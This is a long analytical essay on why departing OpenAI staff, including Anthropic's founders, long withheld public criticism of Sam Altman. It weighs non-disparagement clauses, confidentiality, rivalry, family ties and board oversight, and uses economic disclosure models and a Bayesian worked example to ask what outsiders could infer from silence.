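Beth Barnes signed OpenAI's exit agreement, but she has said that the threat to her equity never affected her decisions. As far as she can remember, it did not occur to her that the company could take the equity back or stop her from selling it. In September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, and in 2023 she sold all of it to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She thought that having signed probably did have some effect, because she wanted AI companies to trust her with confidential information and a reputation for keeping agreements helped with that.

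In a 2024 online discussion of the agreements, Barnes wrote that many researchers and lab employees, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a few people they trusted. She listed what she thought discouraged it most. One reason was confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person saw inside a company, so a non-disparagement clause only matters when the criticism rests on public information. Another was the informal power companies have over their critics. They can become less willing to collaborate, enforce their confidentiality rules more strictly, make life harder for the critic's colleagues, or lie to their own staff about the critic's conduct. She also noted that many people in the field want to be researchers or neutral experts rather than run an advocacy group.

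Barnes was not part of the Anthropic group, whose founders needed little from OpenAI once they had left. Her organization, METR, needs the cooperation of the companies it evaluates. Her denial that money kept her quiet is more believable than most because she had promised most of the money away, though people misjudge their own motives and few would admit to staying silent for money.

Confidentiality probably also discouraged the founders from speaking. Nearly everything in the later accounts of the split was internal information. Even if the founders had never signed a non-disparagement clause, they could have said in January 2021 that they did not trust Altman, but they could not have explained why without disclosing such information. Outsiders could easily have dismissed a bare statement of distrust from people starting a rival company.

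Informal power is harder to document, though OpenAI's boardroom crisis of 2023 offers some evidence. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, gathered material against Altman that included photographs taken with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. He sent the final memos to other directors as disappearing messages, and one director recalled that "he was terrified". After the dismissal, according to someone with knowledge of the conversation, Altman told Mira Murati that his allies were finding "bad things" to damage her reputation and those of others who had moved against him. Altman does not recall the exchange. Sutskever and Murati still worked at OpenAI and had more to fear than somebody who had already left, though people who leave usually still have friends at the company to worry about.

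### Discretion as a professional habit

People in most industries keep quiet about why a colleague left, and AI researchers seem to do the same. A member of the AI safety community published a list of people who had left OpenAI since Anthropic's founding and warned readers not to treat a lack of corrections as confirmation. Staff often cannot talk publicly about departures, so a mistake in the list might go uncorrected.

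Altman's earlier career offers a parallel. Partners at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran before OpenAI, tried to push him out, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's investigation, though Altman maintains that he was never fired. Paul Graham, who had picked Altman as his successor, wrote publicly that he had not wanted him to leave, only to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. According to the New Yorker, Graham had told colleagues in private that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Graham had been Altman's patron and was never an OpenAI employee, so OpenAI's exit papers cannot explain why his public account was gentler.

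Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that people in senior AI policy or safety evaluation jobs have a further reason not to attack AI companies in public, because doing so would make them look partisan. This fits Paul Christiano, who by 2024 was working at the US government's AI Safety Institute. One commenter called him "a very non-disparaging person" who always makes his criticism constructive. Another pointed to a comment in which Christiano had written that OpenAI was probably wrong about something and that its reasoning was motivated. So he was willing to criticise the company's arguments in public, though accusing its chief executive of deceit would have been a much more serious step.

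Dario Amodei's preference for discretion seems to predate any exit agreement. In early 2016, before he joined OpenAI, he debated how to build AI with Greg Brockman and Holden Karnofsky. According to the Journal's account in To Vima, Brockman argued that if the technology was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted the wisdom of broadcasting the boldest expectations, and Amodei thought the government should hear about sensitive matters first. They were discussing the speed of AI progress, not the conduct of executives, and Amodei later became one of the most outspoken public voices on AI's effects. Still, someone who thinks officials should hear difficult news before the public would not naturally take a quarrel at work to a reporter. It is less clear why he would leave the quarrel out of his 2023 Senate testimony.

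By November 2019, Amodei had promised "not to denigrate" colleagues' projects as a term of his promotion, according to an email from Altman to the board. Only Altman's wording is public, so Amodei may have understood the promise differently. As worded, it covered projects, not people. It reads like a rule for debate inside the company, and nothing suggests that it applied after he left. The email does show that somebody thought he had been criticising colleagues' work too freely. By Altman's account, he had already accepted a limit on such criticism in return for authority, so a similar promise on leaving would not have struck him as strange.

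### Friends, relatives and former colleagues

The people in this dispute had been close. Brockman and Daniela Amodei became friends while working at Stripe, a payments company, and he visited the San Francisco house she shared with her brother Dario and Karnofsky, then her fiancé. Brockman tried to hire Dario for OpenAI's founding team and later recruited Daniela. By the end of 2020, Karnofsky was her husband and a member of OpenAI's board.

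Loyalty to the people who stayed is a more plausible explanation for the silence than affection for Brockman or Altman. Affection is a poor explanation because the siblings were shouting at one of the two men and refusing to work with the other by 2020. By Hilton's count, OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members at the time of the split. None went to Anthropic, and four were still at OpenAI when he counted. Anyone who cared about safety at OpenAI had reason not to make those people's work harder. If the leavers had publicly accused management of neglecting safety, managers might have started to see the remaining safety researchers as part of the same faction, and reporters would have asked those researchers whether they agreed.

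A quarrel among executives had already hurt a bystander. During the fight over whether Brockman could join the language-model project, Amodei told a staff meeting that Alec Radford, the researcher whose work had started the GPT series, did not want to work with Brockman. The Journal reports that Radford was mortified and felt the executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. A public argument over the same events would have drawn in many more colleagues.

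The two companies' safety staff also stayed in the same social circle. After the split, OpenAI hired several people from the community that Anthropic's founders came from, including Jan Leike to lead alignment and Daniel Kokotajlo as a researcher. Anthropic had a practical reason to stay on good terms with them, because some might later want to join Anthropic, as Leike did in 2024.

No founder has said they kept quiet for a friend's sake, so that motive is only inferred from circumstances. But the founders do seem to have told people they knew things that they did not tell the public. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, as Fortune (2025) reported, the Amodei siblings described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

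### The interests of a rival

From 2021 the founders also had a business to protect, and its effect on their willingness to criticise OpenAI is not obvious. Anthropic gains customers and recruits if people come to distrust OpenAI, and this is widely known. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders were splitting about $200 billion almost evenly. They have pledged to give away 80%, which weakens the simplest charge of greed. But the size of their holdings still gives sceptics a good reason to discount what they say about OpenAI, and a founder who expects that response gains less by speaking.

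Criticism would also have drawn attention to the founders' own actions at OpenAI. Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible while holding back their release, and that some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. If Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3, had publicly accused OpenAI of moving too fast, its executives could have replied that he had pushed for that speed himself. A lawyer or press adviser would probably have raised this risk, but there is no direct evidence that it worried him.

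Anthropic's later behaviour suggests that commercial interest shaped what it said in public. By early 2026 it was a large company competing with OpenAI for customers, and according to the Journal its staff spoke internally of presenting it as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Its Super Bowl campaign attacked OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in its chatbot but did not name the company. A non-disparagement clause could explain the omission, but advertisers not bound by one also leave out rivals' names.

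The founders may also have wanted OpenAI's cooperation on safety standards. In a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, which a transcript site published as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei described how he thinks such cooperation works. He gave the example of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, whom he has known for 15 years. Their companies compete, but they share safety ideas, and Anthropic buys computing power from Google. Amodei said that trustworthy companies should agree on standards and leave untrustworthy ones having to adopt them too. In 2021 a founder could still have hoped that OpenAI would be one of the trustworthy companies. The pressure Amodei described in 2026 works only if the public can tell which companies behave badly.

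### Amodei's own explanation

Amodei has repeatedly given a simpler reason: arguing with OpenAI would have been a waste of time. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in 2024 why he had left, he said he had his own view of how to develop powerful AI cautiously and honestly, and wanted safety to be more than something a company talks about "because it helps with recruiting" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He rejected two common explanations, that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal and that it had left because it disliked commercialisation. He said there had been many questions about how exactly to do the deal, and that he had taken part in commercialisation himself.

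Amodei then explained why he would not say more. He said that trying to argue with someone else's vision was "incredibly unproductive", even if you thought the other person was dishonest, which you might be wrong about. He thought it was better to leave with people you trusted and run a "clean experiment". If the new company could compete while behaving well, others would copy it, and that would change them far more than an employee arguing with a boss could. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". He said that when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, people at other companies pushed harder for something similar. He called questions of drama "profoundly uninteresting".

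In February 2026 he added a more personal reason, telling the interviewer Nikhil Kamath that if you go off and do your own thing, you are responsible only for your own mistakes and "don't have to answer for anyone else's", according to the transcript on The Singju Post. By June, in the Bloomberg interview, he said openly that he had seen dishonesty and "disturbing patterns of behavior" at OpenAI. He said he had left because he could not trust the people he worked for. Disagreements about safety had not been enough to make him leave, he said, because people at Anthropic disagree with him too. But he still saw no point in arguing. He thought the market and the court of public opinion would decide, and that their verdicts "speak louder than any drama about who left".

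Amodei gave much the same reason for not arguing in all three interviews, but his description of OpenAI changed from a difference in vision to dishonesty, so that reason cannot explain why he became more open. He also argues in public when he thinks the subject deserves it. In the Bloomberg interview he said that he had been "very outspoken" in favour of restricting chip exports to China, although some chip makers he does business with disagree. That was a policy dispute, and he may dislike only personal ones, but he did make personal accusations to his own staff in the March 2026 memo.

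The more serious weakness in Amodei's appeal to public opinion is that customers cannot judge whether an executive kept his promises about a contract unless someone tells them what he promised, though they can compare two companies' products without help. For several years, the people who said they knew what was promised left it out. When Amodei corrected the record about the Microsoft deal, for example, he removed one popular criticism of OpenAI but did not mention the allegation in his own notes about what Altman had told him during the negotiations. He may well have been telling the truth about why he left, but his listeners still knew less about the dispute than he did.

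### Whether they should have spoken

There is a good case for staying silent, especially at the start. In January 2021 the founders had strong suspicions about Altman but incomplete proof, particularly about what he had asked Microsoft for. A public accusation might have wronged him and would have invited a lawsuit. It might also have achieved little, because a long record of small deceptions is hard to explain to people who expect a single large one. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 for not being "consistently candid", the investor Reid Hoffman called around to find out whether he had committed a clear offence. "We were looking for embezzlement, or sexual harassment, and I just found nothing," Hoffman said later.

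The founders also had obligations to former colleagues, who had spoken to them in confidence and still depended on OpenAI for their jobs. An open feud could have ended whatever cooperation on safety remained possible between the two laboratories, and could have made support for safety look like loyalty to one company. Amodei complained in the Fridman interview that arguments over AI regulation had become "flame wars on Twitter" and that nothing good would come of them. A public denunciation might have been counterproductive if private contacts and a good example could persuade OpenAI to adopt better rules.

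Against this, the founders had joined an organisation that promised to act for everybody's benefit, and they founded another that justified its existence by the danger of the technology. In the Bloomberg interview Amodei put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10 to 25%. Someone who believes that, and also believes that the head of a leading laboratory is dishonest, has information that the public badly needs. It is hard to see why the duties of discretion that apply to a quarrel at a software firm should outweigh that need. Distrust also undermines the argument for private persuasion, because there is little point in obtaining assurances you do not believe. Critics have noted that Anthropic has committed to "sound the alarm" if the evidence suggests that AI will be very hard to control. That commitment concerns technical evidence, but the reasoning behind it applies equally to evidence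 about the people in charge.

The founders could also have said something short of a full accusation, such as that they had asked OpenAI to give the safety team the power to stop a release and that OpenAI had refused. This would have disclosed internal information without calling anyone a liar, and OpenAI could have explained its refusal. They also didn't have to praise the company. In the 2024 discussions of Sutskever's departure, one commenter distinguished between leaving out criticism and saying something positive that rules it out. By that distinction, Amodei's farewell prediction that OpenAI would do great things went too far if he already believed what he wrote in his notes.

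On balance, the defence justifies keeping the notes private in 2021. It is weaker for the years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when governments were asking the heads of AI companies how far to trust the industry. The public needed the information more by then, and the founders had less reason to worry about wrecking a young company over a misunderstanding.

### People who were bound, free or released

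One way to estimate how much the non-disparagement clause mattered is to compare people who were under it with people who were not.

| Person or group | Under a non-disparagement clause? | Public criticism of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Never | Harsh claims about Altman in November 2023, about four years after leaving |
| Beth Barnes | Until 2024 | Objected to the clauses and described wider pressures on critics |
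| Most others released in 2024 | Until 2024 | No immediate comment |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Refused to sign | Spoke to the press in 2024, expecting to lose his equity |
| Jan Leike | Not known | Criticised the company publicly when he left in 2024 |
| Anthropic's founders | Probably, on mutual terms | General remarks until about 2025, then more direct ones |

Irving is the most useful case. By October 2019 he was working at DeepMind, a competitor. He seems to have made no public complaints about Altman until the board dismissed Altman, and then was among the first to make serious claims about him. Something other than the clause must have kept him quiet for four years, and it stopped mattering once other people were talking. A lone accuser has to prove everything without help, which is harder than adding to a story that reporters are already checking during a crisis.

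The vast majority of the former employees who received OpenAI's release email in 2024 made no immediate public comment, which did not surprise Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter. A list compiled that spring contained more than 500 former employees who might have signed, and only five of them had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. Piper was confident that far more had been released. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all told her afterwards that they were free, and they had nothing obvious in common that would have led OpenAI to single them out.

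If the non-disparagement clause had been the main thing keeping former employees silent, its removal should have led to many new complaints, and it apparently led to few. That is decent evidence that for most of them the clause mattered less than confidentiality, habit, or having nothing very bad to say. But OpenAI did not lift confidentiality, some people received a narrower release than others, and someone who has said nothing for three years may feel no urge to start once allowed to. The employees with the strongest complaints may also have refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did, so the people later released from the clause may have had milder ones. His case shows that refusing to sign did put money at risk. The clause probably mattered most to people with a specific grievance and a lot of money at stake, and there may not have been many of them.

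The risk of speaking out also depends on what a person wants to say. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that one of his colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. A warning about the whole industry reveals no company secrets and accuses no particular person of lying. Anthropic's founders gave warnings of that kind throughout the years in which they said little about OpenAI. They left out a claim about one named executive, which is the kind of claim that every pressure described here discourages most.

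The comparison cannot separate the causes of the founders' silence. They probably had a mutual agreement that the 2024 release did not cover, so it is not known when, or whether, they became free to speak. They were also competitors, relatives and former friends of the people concerned, and each of these is a reason to stay silent. Their growing frankness after 2025 does little to separate the causes, because by then books and newspapers had published the story, the two companies were fighting over customers and government contracts, and any agreement might have expired. Christiano, who had no competing product to sell, is the closest to a control case. He too made no known public accusation against Altman, which suggests that commercial rivalry was not necessary for silence. But he may have signed OpenAI's standard papers, and he has always been mild in his criticism of everyone.

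## What an outsider could infer from silence

An outsider in early 2021 could not tell which of these reasons applied to whom. People draw conclusions from silence anyway, usually that anyone with an alarming story would have told it by now. Economists have studied when that reasoning works, and it depends on how easily people can speak and how much the audience knows about what might stop them.

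### When silence gives the answer away

The standard argument dates from 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a "persuasion game" between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product and earns a commission on what he sells. He can reveal or conceal any of the data, but he cannot misstate them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him.

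Suppose sellers' goods are scored from 1 to 10 for quality, every score is equally common, and each seller can prove his score. If all the sellers kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 5.5, so every seller with a 6 or better would gain by proving it. Buyers would then know that the silent sellers had 5 or less, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would prove their scores too. The average would fall to 2, sellers with a 3 would follow, and so on until only those with a 1 stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers end up assuming that a salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman can do no better than to reveal everything.

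Milgrom's result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something. OpenAI was in roughly the salesman's position in December 2020. It could have explained why its vice president of research was leaving with several colleagues, but said little beyond their preference for research over products. A reader as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer would have assumed the worst about what OpenAI left out. But companies seldom explain departures even when the reasons are harmless, so that reader would have to think badly of nearly every employer.

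The argument is reversed for former employees, who may have bad news about somebody else and want people to hear it. If they could publish it without harm to themselves, their silence would suggest that they had none, and silence from a dozen of them would be very reassuring.

### When the audience cannot tell who has something to say

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the business. One answer is that investors may not know whether the manager has any news. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) call the result a "benefit of doubt". A silent manager may have no news, so investors cannot assume the worst, and some managers with bad news stay silent because investors can't distinguish them from managers with no news. According to the slides, silence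 is also ambiguous if disclosure is costly, because a manager may have decent news that isn't worth the expense of releasing.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016) describes a seller who tests his product with a test that is occasionally inconclusive. He announces a good result and says nothing about a bad one, so when he is silent, buyers cannot tell whether the result was bad or the test was inconclusive. The paper proves that when buyers are unsure about both the product and what the seller knows, full disclosure is never an equilibrium. Its real-life example is Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general, who told senators 64 times in a four-hour hearing in 2007 that he could not recall. The senators could not be sure whether he was hiding something or had forgotten.

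A secret non-disparagement clause works in a similar way. The clause makes speaking expensive, and because it is secret, outsiders can't tell a former employee who has signed it from one who is content. In one respect OpenAI's outside overseers were worse off than Dye's investors, who know that a manager may have no news and can allow for it. Most outsiders had never heard of OpenAI's clause until May 2024, so they had no reason to discount anyone's silence as evidence of contentment.

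Later events can reveal that someone withheld information earlier. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extended Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared, investors can conclude that the managers had that information all along. Something comparable happened when Geoffrey Irving spoke out about Altman in November 2023, since he had evidently had something to say during the four years he stayed silent about it.

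### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and only show how much the assumptions matter. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of a serious problem at OpenAI at 30%, and believes that people who leave speak out only if there is one. Let *s* be the chance that they stay silent even though there is a problem. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a problem after hearing nothing is

0.3 × *s* / (0.3 × *s* + 0.7).

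A free leaver, who has signed nothing, would speak 60% of the time if there were a problem, so *s* is 0.4. A bound leaver would speak 10% of the time, so *s* is 0.9. AI Business counted at least eleven departures, so the table also shows the result if eleven leavers stay silent.

| Who stays silent | *s* | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody observed yet | – | 30% |
| One free leaver | 0.40 | 15% |
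| One leaver, equally likely to be free or bound | 0.65 | 22% |
| One bound leaver | 0.90 | 28% |
| Eleven bound leavers who decide independently | 0.31 | 12% |
| Eleven bound leavers who share one reason | 0.90 | 28% |
| Eleven free leavers who decide independently | 0.00004 | About 1 in 56,000 |

An outsider who had never heard of the clause would have used the last row and concluded that OpenAI almost certainly had no serious problem. If all eleven were bound for the same reason, the correct probability of a serious problem was still 28%. Keeping the clause secret could therefore do more damage than the clause itself, because it allowed outsiders to be confident on almost no evidence.

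Whether the silences were independent matters nearly as much. The 12% figure assumes that each of the eleven decided alone whether to speak. The Anthropic founders negotiated their exit together, went to work at the same company and had the same commercial interests. If they signed a mutual non-disparagement agreement, it was probably the same one. Their silence is therefore little more evidence than one person's. Paul Christiano left separately and sold nothing, so his silence is closer to a second observation, but silence from two people bound by non-disparagement agreements only lowers the figure to 26%.

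The 60% for a free leaver may also be far too high. Irving was free to speak and waited four years, and most of the people OpenAI released in 2024 made no immediate comment. If a free leaver would speak only 20% of the time, one silence lowers the chance of a problem to about 26%, close to the figure for someone who is bound. Grudges would weaken the inference further. If bound people complained 10% of the time whether or not anything serious was wrong, an outsider could infer nothing from their silence.

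### What the departures themselves conveyed

In December 2020 outsiders had better evidence than silence, because they could see who was leaving. People often leave companies for private reasons, but a vice president of research, a vice president of safety and policy, and a policy director rarely all do so in the same month. Suppose such an exit is three times as likely at a laboratory with a serious problem as at one without. The outsider's estimate of the chance of a serious problem then rises from 30% to 56%, and a single shared silence afterwards, from people bound to keep it, lowers it only to about 54%. The factor of three is also a guess, and it may be too high, because talented researchers also leave together when they have a good idea for a company. With a factor of one and a half, the chance would rise only to 39%.

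Some observers did draw conclusions from the departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had not yet joined OpenAI, posted the company's announcement on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, the day it came out (*Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, Kokotajlo 2020). He asked whether anybody knew what the new project was. One commenter wrote that the departures, including those of Chris Olah and Jack Clark, made him think that OpenAI was having more of a negative impact on AI risk. He said his biggest uncertainty was what Christiano and his team would do. Another replied that Christiano had announced his departure the day before. The first commenter then wondered what alignment research was left at OpenAI, and a third replied that Jan Leike had recently joined to lead it.

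This was a sensible use of thin evidence. Christiano's exit was informative because a business opportunity could not explain it. Leike's arrival was evidence in OpenAI's favor, since a safety researcher had looked at the company and chosen to join, though he could not yet have seen much from the inside. Other participants used Twitter announcements and LinkedIn profiles to work out who had left.

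But early commenters discussed how much safety research OpenAI would have left, and none asked whether an executive had misled anyone. Nothing in the public evidence suggested that one had. An honest disagreement about how fast to commercialise, a struggle over who ran the company, and a chief executive's lie about a contract with Microsoft would each have produced the same group exit. Outsiders could reasonably conclude that something was wrong, but not what it was, how serious it was or who was responsible, so they did not know which document to ask for or whom to question.

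### The non-disparagement canaries

After Vox published the exit documents in May 2024, outsiders knew about the clause but still could not tell who had signed it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from around the end of that month, proposed a remedy. The name comes from "warrant canaries". American authorities can make a company hand over customers' data and forbid it to mention the demand, so some companies posted notices saying they had never received one. If a notice disappeared, readers could guess that the company had since received such a demand.

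The writers compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff, partly with data from AI Watch. They invited people to say, in a comment or by email, if they were not under the obligations, and recorded the answers in a spreadsheet. They explained that if, for example, Bob and Joe both report that they are free, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous.

The list covered more than 500 former employees who could have been offered the agreement, though nobody knew how many had accepted it. Five had said that OpenAI had released them, and another seven had reported that the terms did not apply to them. The writers were most worried about people who now worked on AI policy or safety evaluation. They named five such people, including two of the 2020–2021 leavers, Clark and Christiano. They found it hard to trust anyone to evaluate or regulate AI companies while under a legal duty not to criticise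 one.

Jacob Hilton objected that criticising companies is not part of most of these jobs. He also gave several reasons why people who had been released might not mention it: the legal position was still somewhat unclear, some people were taking time over what to say, most did not want to be linked to a controversy, and many had no wish to criticise OpenAI and so didn't think their status mattered much. One participant was still surprised by the silence of those in policy and evaluation, because he thought they would want to clear the matter up.

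Hilton's argument is stronger for the list as a whole. Only 12 of more than 500 people had reported their status, so not reporting it was normal. If half of the people on the list were free and 5% of those would say so, somebody who said nothing would still have a 49% chance of being free. A canary reveals something about the people who stay silent only if most of the free people respond. It could work better among a few prominent people whom everybody expects to answer, but if all the Anthropic founders had signed the same agreement, none of them could have given an answer that contrasted with the others' silence.

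Warrant canaries are useful because the US government has much less power to make people speak, especially falsely, than to make them keep quiet. Another commenter argued that private contracts may not have that limit. A company that expected canaries might try to require people to deny having signed the agreement, though a court could refuse to enforce that.

The discussion also produced a test for deciding when a non-disparagement clause had influenced someone. The person must have said something bland about OpenAI while in a position of trust that required them to judge it. Another source must then show that they probably knew something bad and withheld it because of the clause rather than ordinary confidentiality. Dario Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023 meets part of this test. He was advising legislators on the industry and did not mention his distrust of OpenAI's chief executive,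 which his notes later showed he had felt for years. But the senators had not asked him to assess OpenAI, and his account of the Microsoft contract was confidential anyway. So even with the notes, an outsider cannot attribute the omission to a non-disparagement agreement.

Beth Barnes preferred a different idea, which she credited to Christiano. A company would mark certain public statements as "underlined", and employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions to them. She thought this would suit a promise to stop development at some level of capability until certain protections were in place. The proposal comes close to restoring Milgrom's conditions, because readers have more reason to trust a statement without objections if they know employees could object easily and safely.

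### What happened when states weakened silence agreements

Evidence from other companies suggests that contracts change what outsiders hear. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois between January 2019 and January 2020 and stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. The paper's definition of these agreements includes non-disparagement clauses, because employers often combine the two.

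Their main evidence was employee reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. They compared the change in reviews in those three states with the change elsewhere, and checked whether the gap was bigger in industries where the agreements are common. The agreements cover between 41% of workers in construction and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. The industry comparison helps rule out the possibility that workers in, say, California had become unhappier in general, which would also have affected reviews in industries with few agreements.

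Sockin, Sojourner and Starr published their results in a scientific journal as *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026). The figures in the table come from the 2022 draft and from *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), the Upjohn Institute's summary of the published version. Aaron Sojourner works at the institute.

| Measure | 2022 draft | Published version |
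|---|---|---|
| Average employer rating | Down about 5% | Down about 6% |
| Mentions of harassment (in the draft, also bullying) | Up 22% | Up 24% |
| Length of the "cons" section | Up 8% | Up about 8% |
| Reviewers hiding details such as their job title | Down 20% | Down, by an amount the summary omits |

The "pros" section did not get longer, so people were not just writing more overall. Ratings fell mainly at firms that already had low ones, and the gap between good and bad employers widened. Dye's argument would predict this, since bad employers had been hard to tell from good ones while their staff kept quiet. The researchers think workers reported more of their bad experiences rather than having more of them.

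The three laws also protected workers against retaliation, so the weaker contracts may not explain all of the effects. The draft attributes 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of the agreements, which may have encouraged people who never read the laws. It also measures only short-run effects, and employers may respond by behaving better over a longer period. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, found that workplace safety and other working conditions improved after states limited the agreements.

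The findings don't apply easily to OpenAI. The laws dealt with unlawful acts in the workplace, while most of what troubled the people who left was probably lawful. California's law had been in force for nearly two years when the founders left, but it covered agreements that employers required as a condition of employment or in return for a raise or bonus. OpenAI's release was an exit document. Glassdoor reviewers can post anonymously, whereas anyone who described Altman's talks with Microsoft would have been easy to identify.

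A story of that kind was more likely to go to reporters. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) examined press coverage of companies headquartered in the same three states from 2018 to 2021. After the laws passed, business journalists published more articles about these companies than about companies elsewhere. The extra coverage was mostly negative and often concerned legal issues, and more articles cited employees or anonymous sources. Investors also reacted more strongly to the coverage, apparently because it contained new information. But the increase in non-financial news came from companies with many employees, where leaks are hard to trace. Only a handful of people at OpenAI could have told a reporter about the Microsoft veto, so a leak would have been easier to trace.

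## What OpenAI's board knew and what it had to find out again

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, so staff could take complaints about him to the directors instead of a reporter. Some of the staff who left in 2020–2021 reportedly took their concerns to the board before leaving, but the directors kept him. Three years later, a board made up mostly of the same people dismissed Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, and they had to gather most of their evidence afresh.

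### The complaints of 2020

The New York Times reported the approach to the board in November 2023, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. According to three people familiar with the attempt, a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had gone to the board with other researchers "to try to push Mr. Altman out". They left after they failed. The passage doesn't name the scientist, but the description fits Dario Amodei. It dates the episode to 2021, but Amodei had already left by then, so at least one detail is inexact.

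They also don't say which directors the group approached, what it alleged, or whether it put anything in writing. The three people's description would fit either a dated list of incidents given to the full board or a few anxious calls to one or two sympathetic directors. Later directors could have found a record only of the list.

Months earlier, according to the Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished, Altman had accused the Amodeis of encouraging negative feedback to the board, which they denied. In the New Yorker's version, which draws on Amodei's notes, Altman said he had it on "good authority" that they were plotting a coup. Altman told the magazine that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

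The siblings' denial is consistent with the Times's account. They denied organising other people's complaints in early 2020, while the Times describes an approach that they or their allies made themselves, apparently later. Altman's original accusation may also have been correct. Either way, the confrontation showed everyone involved that he paid attention to what reached the directors.

Amodei's final condition for staying was that he report directly to the board. Whatever his motive, this would have given the directors a senior source of information who didn't answer to Altman. Helen Toner, who joined the board in 2021, later described the chief executive as a board's "main conduit to the company" and said that the directors' job becomes impossible once they stop trusting him.

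### The directors in 2020 and 2023

| Director | Position | December 2020 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Yes | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI executive | Yes | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder of Quora | Yes | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | Yes |
| Holden Karnofsky | Head of a charitable funder | Yes | No |
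| Reid Hoffman | Investor, co-founder of LinkedIn | Yes | No |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Musk's company Neuralink | Yes | No |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher | No | Yes |

OpenAI's website listed these members in 2021, plus Will Hurd, a former congressman who joined that May and left in 2023. Sue Yoon, another former director, may still have been on the board in December 2020.

Five of the six directors of November 2023, all except Toner, were therefore already on the board when the Anthropic founders left. Three of the four who voted to dismiss Altman (Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley) could have heard the earlier complaint. So turnover doesn't explain why the board had to find out again. Perhaps the complaint never reached all of them, or they heard it and didn't believe it.

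Some directors had information that they did not share with the rest of the board. In 2018, for example, Altman promised Brockman and Sutskever that they could remove him. According to the New Yorker, the board was alarmed when it learned much later that its chief executive had in effect appointed a second board to supervise him. Brockman said the arrangement was informal and that Altman had insisted on it. But Brockman and Sutskever were directors with a duty to inform their colleagues, and they had known about it from the start.

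### Karnofsky's two roles

Holden Karnofsky was the director most likely to have heard the departing staff's side in full. He joined the board in 2017 in connection with a grant from Open Philanthropy, the foundation he ran. An encyclopedia entry, *Holden Karnofsky*, says he married Daniela Amodei that August and served as a director until 2021. She worked at OpenAI from 2018 until the end of 2020, when she left to help start a competitor.

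These relationships gave Karnofsky a personal interest in his wife's standing at OpenAI while she was an executive there, and in Anthropic's success after she left. He could hear at home about Altman's conduct in more detail than any formal complaint would contain, so he had better access to the evidence than any other director. But if he repeated what he heard, the others could fairly ask whether he was speaking as their colleague or as a member of the family, and they had more reason to discount his word than any other director's.

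He had already opposed Altman over OpenAI's new capped-profit structure. According to the New Yorker, he objected in 2019 that it undervalued the nonprofit, saying "I can't do that in good faith", and notes from the time show him voting against it. A lawyer for the board then warned that a dissenting vote might prompt someone to investigate the structure. The minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. If the notes are right, a later director reading the minutes would have wrongly concluded that nobody had voted against the structure.

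Karnofsky seems to have stayed on the board for several months after the split, since the website listed him alongside Hurd. Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined in September 2021, probably in his place. Karnofsky said he left because his wife had helped launch Anthropic, which created a potential conflict of interest. In a later online disclosure, he wrote that her pledge to give away most of her Anthropic equity was not legally binding and did not cover her OpenAI equity. He also wrote that he planned to be highly transparent about the conflict and that he often raised it at the start of meetings.

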